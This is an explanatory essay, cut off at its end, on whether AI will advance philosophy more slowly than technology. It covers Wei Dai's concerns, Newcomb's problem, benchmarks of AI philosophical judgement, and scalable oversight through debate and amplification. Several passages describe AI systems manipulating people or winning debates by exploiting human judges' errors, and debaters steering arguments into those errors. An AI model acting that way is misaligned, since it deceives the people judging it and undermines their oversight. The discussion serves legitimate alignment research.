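# Will AI speed up or slow down philosophical progress relative to technology?

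## The question and why relative speed matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the pace of discovery more in some fields than in others. Philosophical forecasting is the attempt to predict how AI technologies, and proposals for making AI safe, will change the pace of philosophy relative to science, engineering and other fields. The name comes from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who did early work on digital currency and later turned to decision theory and AI. In August 2019 he published on the forum LessWrong a list of open questions titled *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. One item on the list asked how different technologies and safety proposals are "likely to affect future philosophical progress (relative to other kinds of progress)".

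The words in brackets matter most. In the comments, a reader suggested that philosophers should instead explain as rigorously as they could why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would be dangerous. Dai replied that his list already contained part of that case. He thinks AGI is dangerous partly because it will probably "differentially accelerate other forms of intellectual progress" and leave philosophy behind. The reader accepted this point but still put the better-known arguments first.

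Few people have taken up the question since. In a later post, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find and that nobody had raised the subject. The research group Forethought has since interviewed him about it in *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, and one topic was whether the wisdom of the best AI systems must lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

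### What counts as progress in philosophy

Philosophical progress here means moving towards correct, well-supported answers to questions that we have no agreed way to settle, such as whether we have free will. The boiling point of xenon is not such a question, because anyone who doubts the answer can measure it.

The definition assumes that correct answers exist. One commenter under Dai's list denied this for much of ethics. The commenter argued that no argument for any moral theory could ever be rigorous enough to establish it, and that people sent to look for one will only end up frustrated. If that is right, AI has nothing to speed up in that part of philosophy, and the forecast applies only to the rest.

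Progress is harder to measure than to define. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers measures it by collective convergence to the truth, meaning how much more experts come to agree, over some period, on the right answers to the questions that were big at its start. He concludes that philosophy falls well short of the hard sciences by this measure. He compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

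Chalmers's other evidence is a survey he helped run in 2009 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. It went to some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and about 47% of them answered its 30 questions. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, drew more than 80% support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support.

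PhilPapers repeated its 2009 survey in 2020 with a broader population and 1,785 respondents. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52% of respondents accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind and 32% reject it. On the basic theory of ethics, 37% favour virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some respondents endorsing more than one. Because the two surveys covered different populations, their totals are not directly comparable. But among philosophers who answered both, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points relative to the rival views.

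Even so, 47% of the 2020 respondents said that philosophy had made a little progress and 42% said a lot, while 4% said none. Chalmers agrees that there has been some. Philosophers have refuted particular theories, worked out which views commit a person to which others, and come to understand the big questions much better, but they have not agreed on the answers. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophers have greatly increased their output over the long run without converging on these questions. The number of papers may therefore be a misleading measure of progress, since AI could multiply philosophical text many times over without settling any disputes.

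Agreement is an imperfect measure of philosophical progress, because people can agree on something false. Julia Smith (2024) explores this problem in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in voting theory. According to the theorem, if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time.

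A majority among philosophers is evidence of truth only if philosophers judge independently enough and are, on average, more likely to be right than wrong. Smith accepts the first condition, since philosophers seldom adopt a view just because a colleague holds it. She doubts the second because people weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe, and intelligence does not protect them from this. In a 1979 experiment that she cites, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Smith thinks that other disciplines have ways of reducing this bias that philosophy lacks, and she concludes that, for many questions, agreement among philosophers gives no reason to believe what they agree on.

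That conclusion is strong, and the death-penalty experiment did not test philosophers on philosophy. Her premise is also weaker than it may sound. She argues that we lack good grounds for thinking philosophers do better than chance, not that we have grounds for thinking they do worse. Still, one result from the 2020 survey is troubling. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% endorsed theism, against 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to enter the field, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

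AI makes the independence condition less likely to hold than Smith found. If thousands of people take their philosophical views from the same AI system, they may converge quickly, but their agreement would be about as much evidence as the system's opinion alone.

### Why the ratio matters

Differential progress means one field advancing faster than another, and the ratio of their speeds is what matters. The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop technology altogether and recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended this idea from technology to intellectual work in general. They wanted progress on the scientific and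 philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace progress on making AI more capable.

A year later, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, warned, much as Dai does, that fast development may produce extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well. The essay proposed greater philosophical sophistication as one remedy.

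Philosophy could fall behind technology even if AI speeds up both. Suppose AI makes technology progress 10 times faster and philosophy 2 times faster. Ten years would then bring as much progress as 100 years at today's pace in technology, but only 20 in philosophy, so philosophy would fall 80 years behind.

Suppose further that every ten years' worth of new technology, at today's pace, raises one hard ethical question, and that philosophers now take ten years to answer one. Without AI, philosophers keep up with the new questions. With AI, ten questions arise each decade and philosophers answer two. If AI made both fields 10 times faster, philosophers would still keep up.

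The numbers are made up, and two of the assumptions could fail. Faster technological progress may not raise proportionally more questions, and nobody has a good way to measure a year's worth of philosophical progress, for the reasons Smith and Chalmers give. The ratio matters to people who have to decide what to do with the technology, but someone who only wants to know whether free will exists may be happy with the doubled pace and not care about the ratio.

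Dai's remedy starts from his view, in *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, that philosophy is normally "extremely slow". He argues that it is therefore best used to develop faster ways of solving problems. Philosophers worked on the method of science, for example, and scientists used that method to answer individual questions. He suggests trying the same with philosophy itself through metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

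### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, will be the example throughout because it is easy to state, involves simple arithmetic, and has remained unsettled since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the closed box if the forecast was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that you would take both. The boxes are now in front of you, and nobody will change their contents.

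Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If you take only the closed box, there is a 99% chance that it holds the million, so the expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If you take both, there is only a 1% chance that the million is there, so the expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

On this reasoning, taking one box is much better than taking both. It remains better as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

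Causal decision theorists accept the 99% and the arithmetic, but they deny that this is the right calculation, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Let *p* be the probability, before you choose, that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

An experiment would not settle the dispute. If a thousand people played, those who took one box would on average walk away far richer, as both camps predict. The causal theorist replies that the one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor had left for them, and that each of them still passed up $1,000. The camps disagree about what makes a choice rational, which more data or better arithmetic cannot resolve. According to Chalmers, philosophical arguments nearly always rest on some premise that an opponent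 can reject without giving up too much else they believe. Here each camp rejects the other's rule for evaluating a choice.

Of the philosophers who knew Newcomb's problem well enough to answer in 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% one. Specialists agree much more. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the figures down by field, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes and 21% would take one. The post calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, and an outsider has no neutral way to test whether it reflects expertise or shared training.

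### What Dai fears from a lag

Dai expects AI to help philosophy least, chiefly because good philosophy is hard to recognise and hard to learn from examples. He set out some of his reasons in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post that compares philosophy with the malformed hands in early AI-generated pictures. A commenter asked what would go wrong if AI systems did not become competent at philosophy in time, and Dai named three harms.

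First, he expects that the effort to align very powerful AI would fail. He gave no argument at the time, but his 2019 list supplies one. The list includes the standard disputes in decision theory, the question of how two merging AI systems should combine their preferences, and the theory of games between programs that can read each other's code. A program whose rivals can read its code is in much the same position as the player in Newcomb's problem, because a rival can predict what it will do. Its designers have to give it some way of choosing, and whether that way is mistaken depends on a question philosophers have not settled.

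People might also misuse new technology, and this harm depends most directly on how fast philosophy progresses relative to technology. Wei Dai's example is value lock-in. If AI makes it possible to fix a person's or a society's values permanently, he suggests, many might do so immediately to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology, and any mistakes in their views would become permanent too. He has since added on the Effective Altruism Forum that morality is largely a contest for status and that people lose status by saying so, which would make it hard to talk anyone out of locking in their values. He sees the same failing in AI development today, where some enthusiasts press ahead without regard to safety because they believe AI will come to share their values by itself.

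Developers may also optimise AI systems to persuade, and people would not know how to defend themselves against philosophical arguments that are bad but convincing. People can check a suspect arithmetic proof step by step, but they have no comparable way to check an AI system's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or its arguments about whom to obey or what to sacrifice. Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take at least several decades. The danger arises if AI systems get better at winning arguments faster than people get better at judging them, even if technology in general does not outpace philosophy.

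The commenter was not convinced that philosophy deserved special attention. An AI system might equally propose bad economic policies that look good, so the commenter suggested working on the general problem of judging what AI systems produce. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. On his account, a lag is dangerous to the extent that it leads to choices nobody can undo. It is unclear how many such choices people will have to make in the coming decades, and some researchers think philosophy can safely wait until AI is under control. Dai wrote that his answer to many of the commenter's questions was "I'm pretty uncertain, and that uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk."

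## Whether AI will be worse at philosophy than at science

Dai expects AI to help philosophy least, because of how developers train AI systems. A system learns from examples and from feedback on its attempts, and both are much easier to supply in some fields than in others. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), he used image generators as a warning. They could produce convincing landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs on one hand. He said in the comments that no human artist who could paint landscapes that well would draw hands that badly. So an AI system can be far behind in one skill while doing well in others that people usually learn along with it.

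### Dai's case

Dai argues that good examples of philosophy are scarce. Philosophy makes up a small part of the text that language models learn from, and much of it doesn't help. Good training pictures of hands were scarce too, since most hands in photographs are tiny or partly hidden. But developers can photograph more hands, and they can get more solved mathematics problems by letting a model attempt new ones and keeping the answers that pass a check. Nobody can produce good philosophy, or get feedback on a new attempt at it, as quickly.

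People also know how hands work, and one repair tool of the time relied on the fact that a hand is a compact three-dimensional object. Philosophers have no comparably explicit account of what makes their reasoning correct for engineers to build into a system. Errors in philosophy are also harder to spot than a sixth finger on a hand, since a bad argument about free will can look sound even to a professor.

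AI has since become much better at drawing hands, as Dai acknowledged in a later comment. That fits his argument, since he had written that the problem was ultimately not very hard because people spot the mistakes at once and developers can add photographs until the mistakes stop. He also noted that the leading models of 2025 still could not count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and another answered twelve. AI could draw convincing hands before it could reliably count fingers, so convincing philosophy may also be a poor sign of understanding.

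A commenter pointed out that Dai had conflated two possibilities. There might be plenty of good philosophy that is hard to collect, or people might be unable to tell good philosophy from bad well enough to collect it. Dai replied that he was unsure and gave some weight to both. A developer could solve a collection problem by paying philosophers to pick out the good texts, but this would not help if each philosopher picked different ones. Most of Dai's case therefore depends on whether people can recognise good philosophy and how long it takes them.

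### How slow judging limits the gain

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in some field *k* times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old pace. A job that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people. If it can do 95% of the work in a branch of mathematics where computers check the proofs, a year's work takes 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 years, and the field moves about 17 times faster. If half the work in philosophy is people reading arguments and judging whether they are good, AI can speed up only the other half. A year's work then takes 0.505 years, and philosophy moves about twice as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the mathematics would move 20 times faster and philosophy only twice as fast.

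Those shares are invented, but judging philosophy does take time. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) scored objections to philosophical and political arguments by hand in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, and even short objections took them 5 to 15 minutes each. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to score a thousand AI-written objections.

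Journals already face a version of this problem. A philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) reported that AI-written submissions often contain an interesting idea that deserves a good paper, but that about half seemed to make the same claim, that AI cannot be a knower. A referee has to read a submission to find out whether it contains an interesting idea or repeats that claim.

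AI could get past the limit by also doing the judging, which would raise *f*. That would count as progress only if AI judges philosophy well, which Dai doubts.

Laboratory science also has a bottleneck. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a visiting scholar at Forethought, points out in the guest post *Can AI do philosophy?* that finding the right answer to Newcomb's problem requires no experiment. Once there are enormous numbers of capable AI systems, the slowest step in many sciences will be dealing with the physical world, which philosophy doesn't require. If clinical trials take up half the time needed to develop a drug, faster thinking can at most double the pace there too. Philosophy might therefore lag well behind mathematics and software but still keep up with medicine. Keeping up with medicine would do little to ease Dai's worry about AI development, because AI is software.

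### Is philosophy just another science?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, rejects the sharp contrast between philosophy and science. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, he holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers have their own methods, but these are not starkly different from other researchers' methods, and the field advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than through a few visionaries. Williamson usually defends this view by going through the alleged differences and arguing that each one misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences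 or is minor.

The post's author reasoned that if AI can carry out the methods of the sciences, and philosophy largely shares them, AI should be able to do philosophy too. If philosophy advances in small steps, many copies of an AI system could also work on its subproblems at once. Yet the author, who had leaned towards Williamson in an earlier note, now thought Dai more likely to be right, though without much confidence.

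Dai replied that if philosophy is one more science, Williamson has to explain why people understand its nature so much less well than that of mathematics or the other sciences. Mathematics has logic and set theory, which define exactly what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that covers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. He wrote that both are far from perfect, but that philosophy has nothing even remotely like them. In his view, people can formalise mathematics and science, make faster progress in them and improve AI's ability at them because people understand what those fields are.

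The reply works better for mathematics than for natural science. A computer can check a proof because logicians worked out what a proof is. But nobody can run Solomonoff induction, which would take infinite computation, and chemists have never needed it. They can find out that a theory is wrong by doing experiments. Philosophers have neither proof-checkers nor experiments for their central disputes, so Dai's conclusion may still hold even if formalisation matters less than he suggests.

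Dai also draws on his experience in cryptography. Many people in that field are highly intelligent, careful, and better than he is at technical work, but he finds that most are not particularly good at philosophy. This suggests that philosophy takes some further ability, but the evidence is weak because cryptographers get little practice in philosophy and the assessment is Dai's own.

Part of the lag may come from the way people use the word "philosophy". Physics and logic were once branches of philosophy, and people stopped calling them philosophy after finding reliable methods for them. If AI supplies a reliable method for answering some philosophical question, people may move that question to another field too, and philosophy will look as stuck as before.

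Even if Williamson is right about methods, AI may advance philosophy more slowly than science because of money. According to the earlier note, the direct economic incentives to automate science and technology are stronger than those to automate philosophy, though companies might invest in philosophy if a lack of it began to hold technology back. Dai complained in 2024 that more people were visibly working on AI's hands than on its philosophical reasoning, and he imagined a saner world with massive prizes for good ideas. Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* now offers $11,000 in prizes, funded by Forethought, for essays written mainly by AI. A lag that came only from weak incentives would be easier to fix than the one Dai describes, because a government or a charity could pay for the work.

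### Capability and disposition

Bentham's Bulldog also argues from evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, which solving Newcomb's problem didn't help with. It still produced a general ability to reason, which people later used in philosophy. Developers will deliberately aim for clear thinking, so they should be able to do better. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

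This argument assumes that people are already reasonably good at philosophy, which Smith's doubts about agreement among philosophers call into question. The post concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with mistaken starting points would stay mistaken. The 60% figure also concerns what is possible at some point, so AI could reach the right answers and still lag during the decades when people most need them.

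In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI's capability to do good philosophy and its disposition to do it. He is interested in philosophy as a way of extending concepts to cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those on which a person or an AI system has learned to judge. He expects the capability to come eventually by default, because a superintelligent system would know better than people do how they would extend their own concepts. He thinks the main challenge is getting the system to reason that way when it acts.

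His chief example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable system would have ways of influencing people that nobody had considered, some of them too complicated to explain. It might be able to predict which of these methods people would object to after long reflection, and use them anyway.

To train a system out of this, people have to judge its philosophical reasoning. They can grade a system's short-term forecasts against what happens, but ethics has no such outcomes to check against. Carlsmith adds that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept like manipulation, only a way that people would endorse, so a system might not arrive at it just by reasoning well.

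"Eventually" allows for the lag that Dai fears, and Carlsmith accepts that it may matter how early the capability arrives. In a comment under the essay, Dai asked what would happen if AI surpassed people in most areas while its philosophy lagged or became distorted. He thought it would then be too late to stop. He later saw a narrow way out if the AI systems themselves realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications, but by default he expects them to lack that insight too.

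### AI's record so far

AI's progress in mathematics is easy to measure. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Philosophy has no comparable scores because nobody has an answer key. Decision theory comes closest to having one. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems in 2024. A newer test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld, about situations in which someone accurately predicts an AI system's behaviour or the system deals with near copies of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude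 Fable 5 got 98% of them right. That result shows no sign of a lag, but these questions have correct answers. The researchers leave another 130 questions, about a model's attitudes in decision theory, out of the score. A model can therefore score almost perfectly without helping to settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

The same team also tests something closer to philosophical judgement. They ask a model how good a particular objection to an argument is, rather than whether utilitarianism is true, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an objection.

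One argument in their dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave it 0.9. The objection is bad because that premise only reports a belief. A better objection is that the moral claim comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true.

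Two experts both rated 209 objections in 2025. The second expert's ratings differed from the main rater's by an average of 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.208. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it does not carry over to this task. The same would follow from Dai's argument. The problem may extend beyond philosophy. The team's 2026 post cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The report found that AI agents were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify but had significantly worse judgement than human experts.

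By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections. A model's score is now the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The research group Epoch AI puts the highest achievable score at about 85, because the experts do not agree perfectly with one another. The team combines this score with DTBench and with a test of whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the combined index, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91.

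Models' scores for judging objections have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that they will start to reach the ceiling in about August 2027. That would be only a year after AI reached the top of FrontierMath, but rating someone else's objection is much easier than solving a research-level problem.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model judges as these experts do, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections. Still, the experts' discussions count somewhat against Dai. Four to six of them separately rated a test set of 52 objections, then discussed their differences. They settled all but three of the large disagreements and largely agreed on the strength of one objection despite disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right. So people with similar interests can recognise a good philosophical argument. But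 the discussions took seven or eight hours, which supports Dai's view that feedback in philosophy is slow.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models do some philosophy as well as grade it. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to a definition, another copy repaired the definition, and they repeated this for 20 concepts. When a game was defined as an activity done for fun, the model offered the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the match, which all five human raters accepted.

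But they accepted only 32% of the 60 counterexamples they saw, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had produced them, accepted 60%. In longer runs with a mixture of models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after the second round.

No people played the game under the same conditions, so the experiment does not show that AI is worse at it than philosophers are. The human raters (the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy) also disagreed with one another fairly often. The model's leniency is more worrying. It accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as people did, which makes it a doubtful replacement for them as a judge, and without such a replacement human reading time still limits the pace.

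Tests of this sort are rare. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that most evaluations of AI's "moral reasoning" measure whether its values match people's, and far fewer measure whether it can reason from a principle to a verdict. Much of the remaining evidence is impressions and single cases. For example, one reader, Bentham's Bulldog, ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

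The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has knowingly published an article that Claude mostly wrote. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much as a "heavy-handed supervisor" would with a doctoral student. AI can evidently write publishable philosophy when an expert chooses what to argue and catches the mistakes, but both tasks take the kind of judgement that Dai expects AI to lack.

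Goodsell and Thornley's competition should provide better evidence when the results come out at the end of January 2027. Chalmers and other philosophers are judging the essays. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) says that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. The judges will also see only the essays that people chose to enter, at most three from each entrant. An excellent winning essay would show that AI can sometimes produce good philosophy, but not how many bad essays the entrant had to read to find it.

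## What debate, amplification and imitation would do to philosophy

People judge philosophy slowly, and current models are not reliable enough to do it for them. One response, called scalable oversight, is to make the judging easier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Debate and amplification both work this way. In imitation, a model instead learns from what people have already written or done.

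### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of an AI system give opposing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Over many questions, the developer adjusts the system to make winning moves more likely. Later, a model of the judge can do most of the judging. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

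The paper's main theoretical result is that a judge working in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one side's case can settle only problems whose answers have short, checkable proofs.

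Chess illustrates how debate works. Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win within 40 turns. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁴⁰, or roughly 10⁵⁹, possible games, far too many to examine. But if one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and neither makes a mistake, the judge can watch a single game and see who wins. The debaters search for the best moves, so the judge only has to recognise checkmate.

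There is no agreed test for which answer to Newcomb's problem is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured argument for the safety of a system trained through debate. In its version, one debater, Alice, breaks her case into subclaims, and the other, Bob, says how probable he finds each one. Suppose Alice argues for taking one box. Her subclaims are that the predictor is right 99% of the time, that one-boxers can therefore expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and that a rational person picks the option with the higher figure. Bob accepts the first two and disputes the last. The judge must then decide which rule for choosing is correct, which is the original dispute. Debate is a quick way to locate the disagreement and remove any arithmetic errors, but a judge who leans towards causal decision theory will train the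 debaters to argue for two boxes.

Even so, debate could save a lot of time. Marie Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, expects it to improve judging because people can often assess a flaw they could not have found, and because they assess one subclaim instead of a whole case. Suppose, as before, that judging is half the work in philosophy and that AI does the rest 100 times faster. If debate also cut judging time to a tenth, a year's work would take 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 years, and philosophy would move about 18 times faster, compared with about twice as fast without debate. But Bob picks the subclaim on which he has the best chance, and in philosophy that is likely to be the one that takes longest to think about.

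UK AISI expects the gains to come in AI research rather than philosophy. Its team imagines an AI agent that does one or two weeks of human AI research in 12 hours, working in a sealed data centre. In calendar time that is 14 to 28 times faster, not counting the time that experiments take. The team left out questions that involve value judgements and chose a subject in which it expects people to be less systematically biased. It also has little evidence on how well debate works in practice, since most experiments have used simple debates about QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers are in the text.

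### Knowing when to stop

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that there may be no fixed number of debate rounds that is enough for every philosophical problem. He contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds in which people find and fix its flaws. The PSPACE result does not resolve this concern, because it allows longer debates for longer questions only where the length of the question limits how many rounds the debate needs.

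He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary computer solves a problem by writing an answer and stopping. Schmidhuber's computer can revise its answer after writing it. It solves the problem if it makes only finitely many changes and the last version is right, even if it never stops running.

Such a machine can do more than any ordinary computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This machine writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. Its last answer is always right, but someone who reads "no" after a million steps cannot tell whether that is the last answer.

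Philosophers' modest preference for two boxes in Newcomb's problem may be like that "no". A developer has to end each debate at some point and reward whichever side is ahead, so a system might learn which arguments win after ten rounds, even when an eleventh would reverse the result. Dai's comparison assumes that philosophers would eventually reach the right answer and keep it, but nobody has shown that they would. Without that assumption, it is even less clear when a developer should stop a debate.

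### Unfamiliar questions

In May 2025, Dai commented under UK AISI's safety case that he worried debaters would push their judges out of distribution, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. Buhl asked whether he meant that simulated judges might face unfamiliar questions once the system was in use. Her team planned to keep the questions similar and to continue training the system throughout. Dai replied that he also meant human judges during training. Someone who has never considered a type of question may give a confused answer, need a long time to reason it through, or fall for an argument that works on them much as a "jailbreak" prompt works on a chatbot.

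Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, broadly agreed. He proposed assuming that people are right most of the time about the questions they normally face, and looking for forms of debate that report uncertainty when the questions become too different from those.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sketches a related method. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may then overrule the human judge, as long as his rule for doing so covers no more than that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would hold up despite that many human errors. If the fraction is 1%, Bob could overrule the judge on 100 of every 10,000 questions. In Newcomb's problem he needs only one, the question of which rule for choosing is correct. He could overrule the judge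 on it whether Alice argued for one box or two, so she could not establish either answer.

The institute acknowledges that although people might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, trained debaters could steer nearly every argument into that 1%. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers to check people against. One reply was that bigger teams with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. That second method sets ε by how cautious the system can be while remaining useful, which may be less cautious than users need.

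Irving had also suggested turning parts of a subject into mathematics or code, so that less would depend on human judgement. Dai answered that philosophy moves too slowly for anyone to become confident in such a formalisation quickly. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving thought they had stood the test of time like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai expected disaster if judges relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question in a debate, especially if anyone was trying to exploit the errors.

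Irving replied that people can know the limits of a theory without knowing its successor. Physicists know the energies and lengths at which they have tested Newton's laws, and they began to see the laws' limits long before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics. So even if AI systems had a better theory that people could not get out of them, debaters could still show that a question lay outside the range where the known theory had been tested, and the system could decline to answer it.

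Decision theory has something like a tested range, the ordinary cases in which a choice is not evidence of anything it cannot affect. Evidential and causal theorists give the same advice in those cases. A system could answer questions about them and decline Newcomb's problem. That might well be safe, but philosophy would gain nothing from it, while science would keep speeding up wherever people could check the results. Irving accepts that declining limits what people can get from AI, and that it fails if success requires the better theory, for instance in a contest between AI systems. Programs that can read each other's code may end up in such a contest.

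Dai also objected that human philosophy is path dependent, in that people accept a mistaken idea and are then hard to talk out of it. He pointed to the split between the analytic and continental traditions in Western philosophy, and to analytic philosophers who disagree strongly and rarely change their minds. He hopes that people can make progress if left to themselves, but thinks the process is too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. AI systems that learn to win debates would put a lot of pressure on it.

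Martín Soto, who also worked at the institute, disagreed with Dai about what kind of problem this is. He wrote that some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and that these will cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy. He put ethics and decision theory among the questions that have no true answer, where people can only deliberate until they discover what they want. He had some sympathy for the fear that people will choose a bad way of deliberating and waste most of the future's value, but he saw this as a separate problem from making debate work.

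If Soto is right, Newcomb's problem has no correct answer for AI to help anyone reach. But a developer who relied on his view would first have to know which questions have no true answer, and philosophers disagree about that too. Path dependence would also remain a problem, because what people decide they want could depend on which arguments they heard first.

### Amplification

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of an AI assistant. The person combines the replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model then becomes the assistant for the next round. If every question splits into ten, five levels produce 100,000 small questions. Irving describes both amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate a huge computation that one could, in principle, carry out by following every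 branch.

Amplification suits mathematics, where a long proof breaks into lemmas that a computer can check separately. It would also help with parts of Newcomb's problem. One copy could work out what evidential decision theory recommends, another could do the same for causal decision theory, and others could collect the objections to each. The person would still have to decide which theory is right. They could split that question too, by asking whether a rule is faulty if its followers predictably end up poorer, and whether a rule is faulty if it tells people to leave a guaranteed $1,000 behind. But answering either question would require taking a side in the original dispute.

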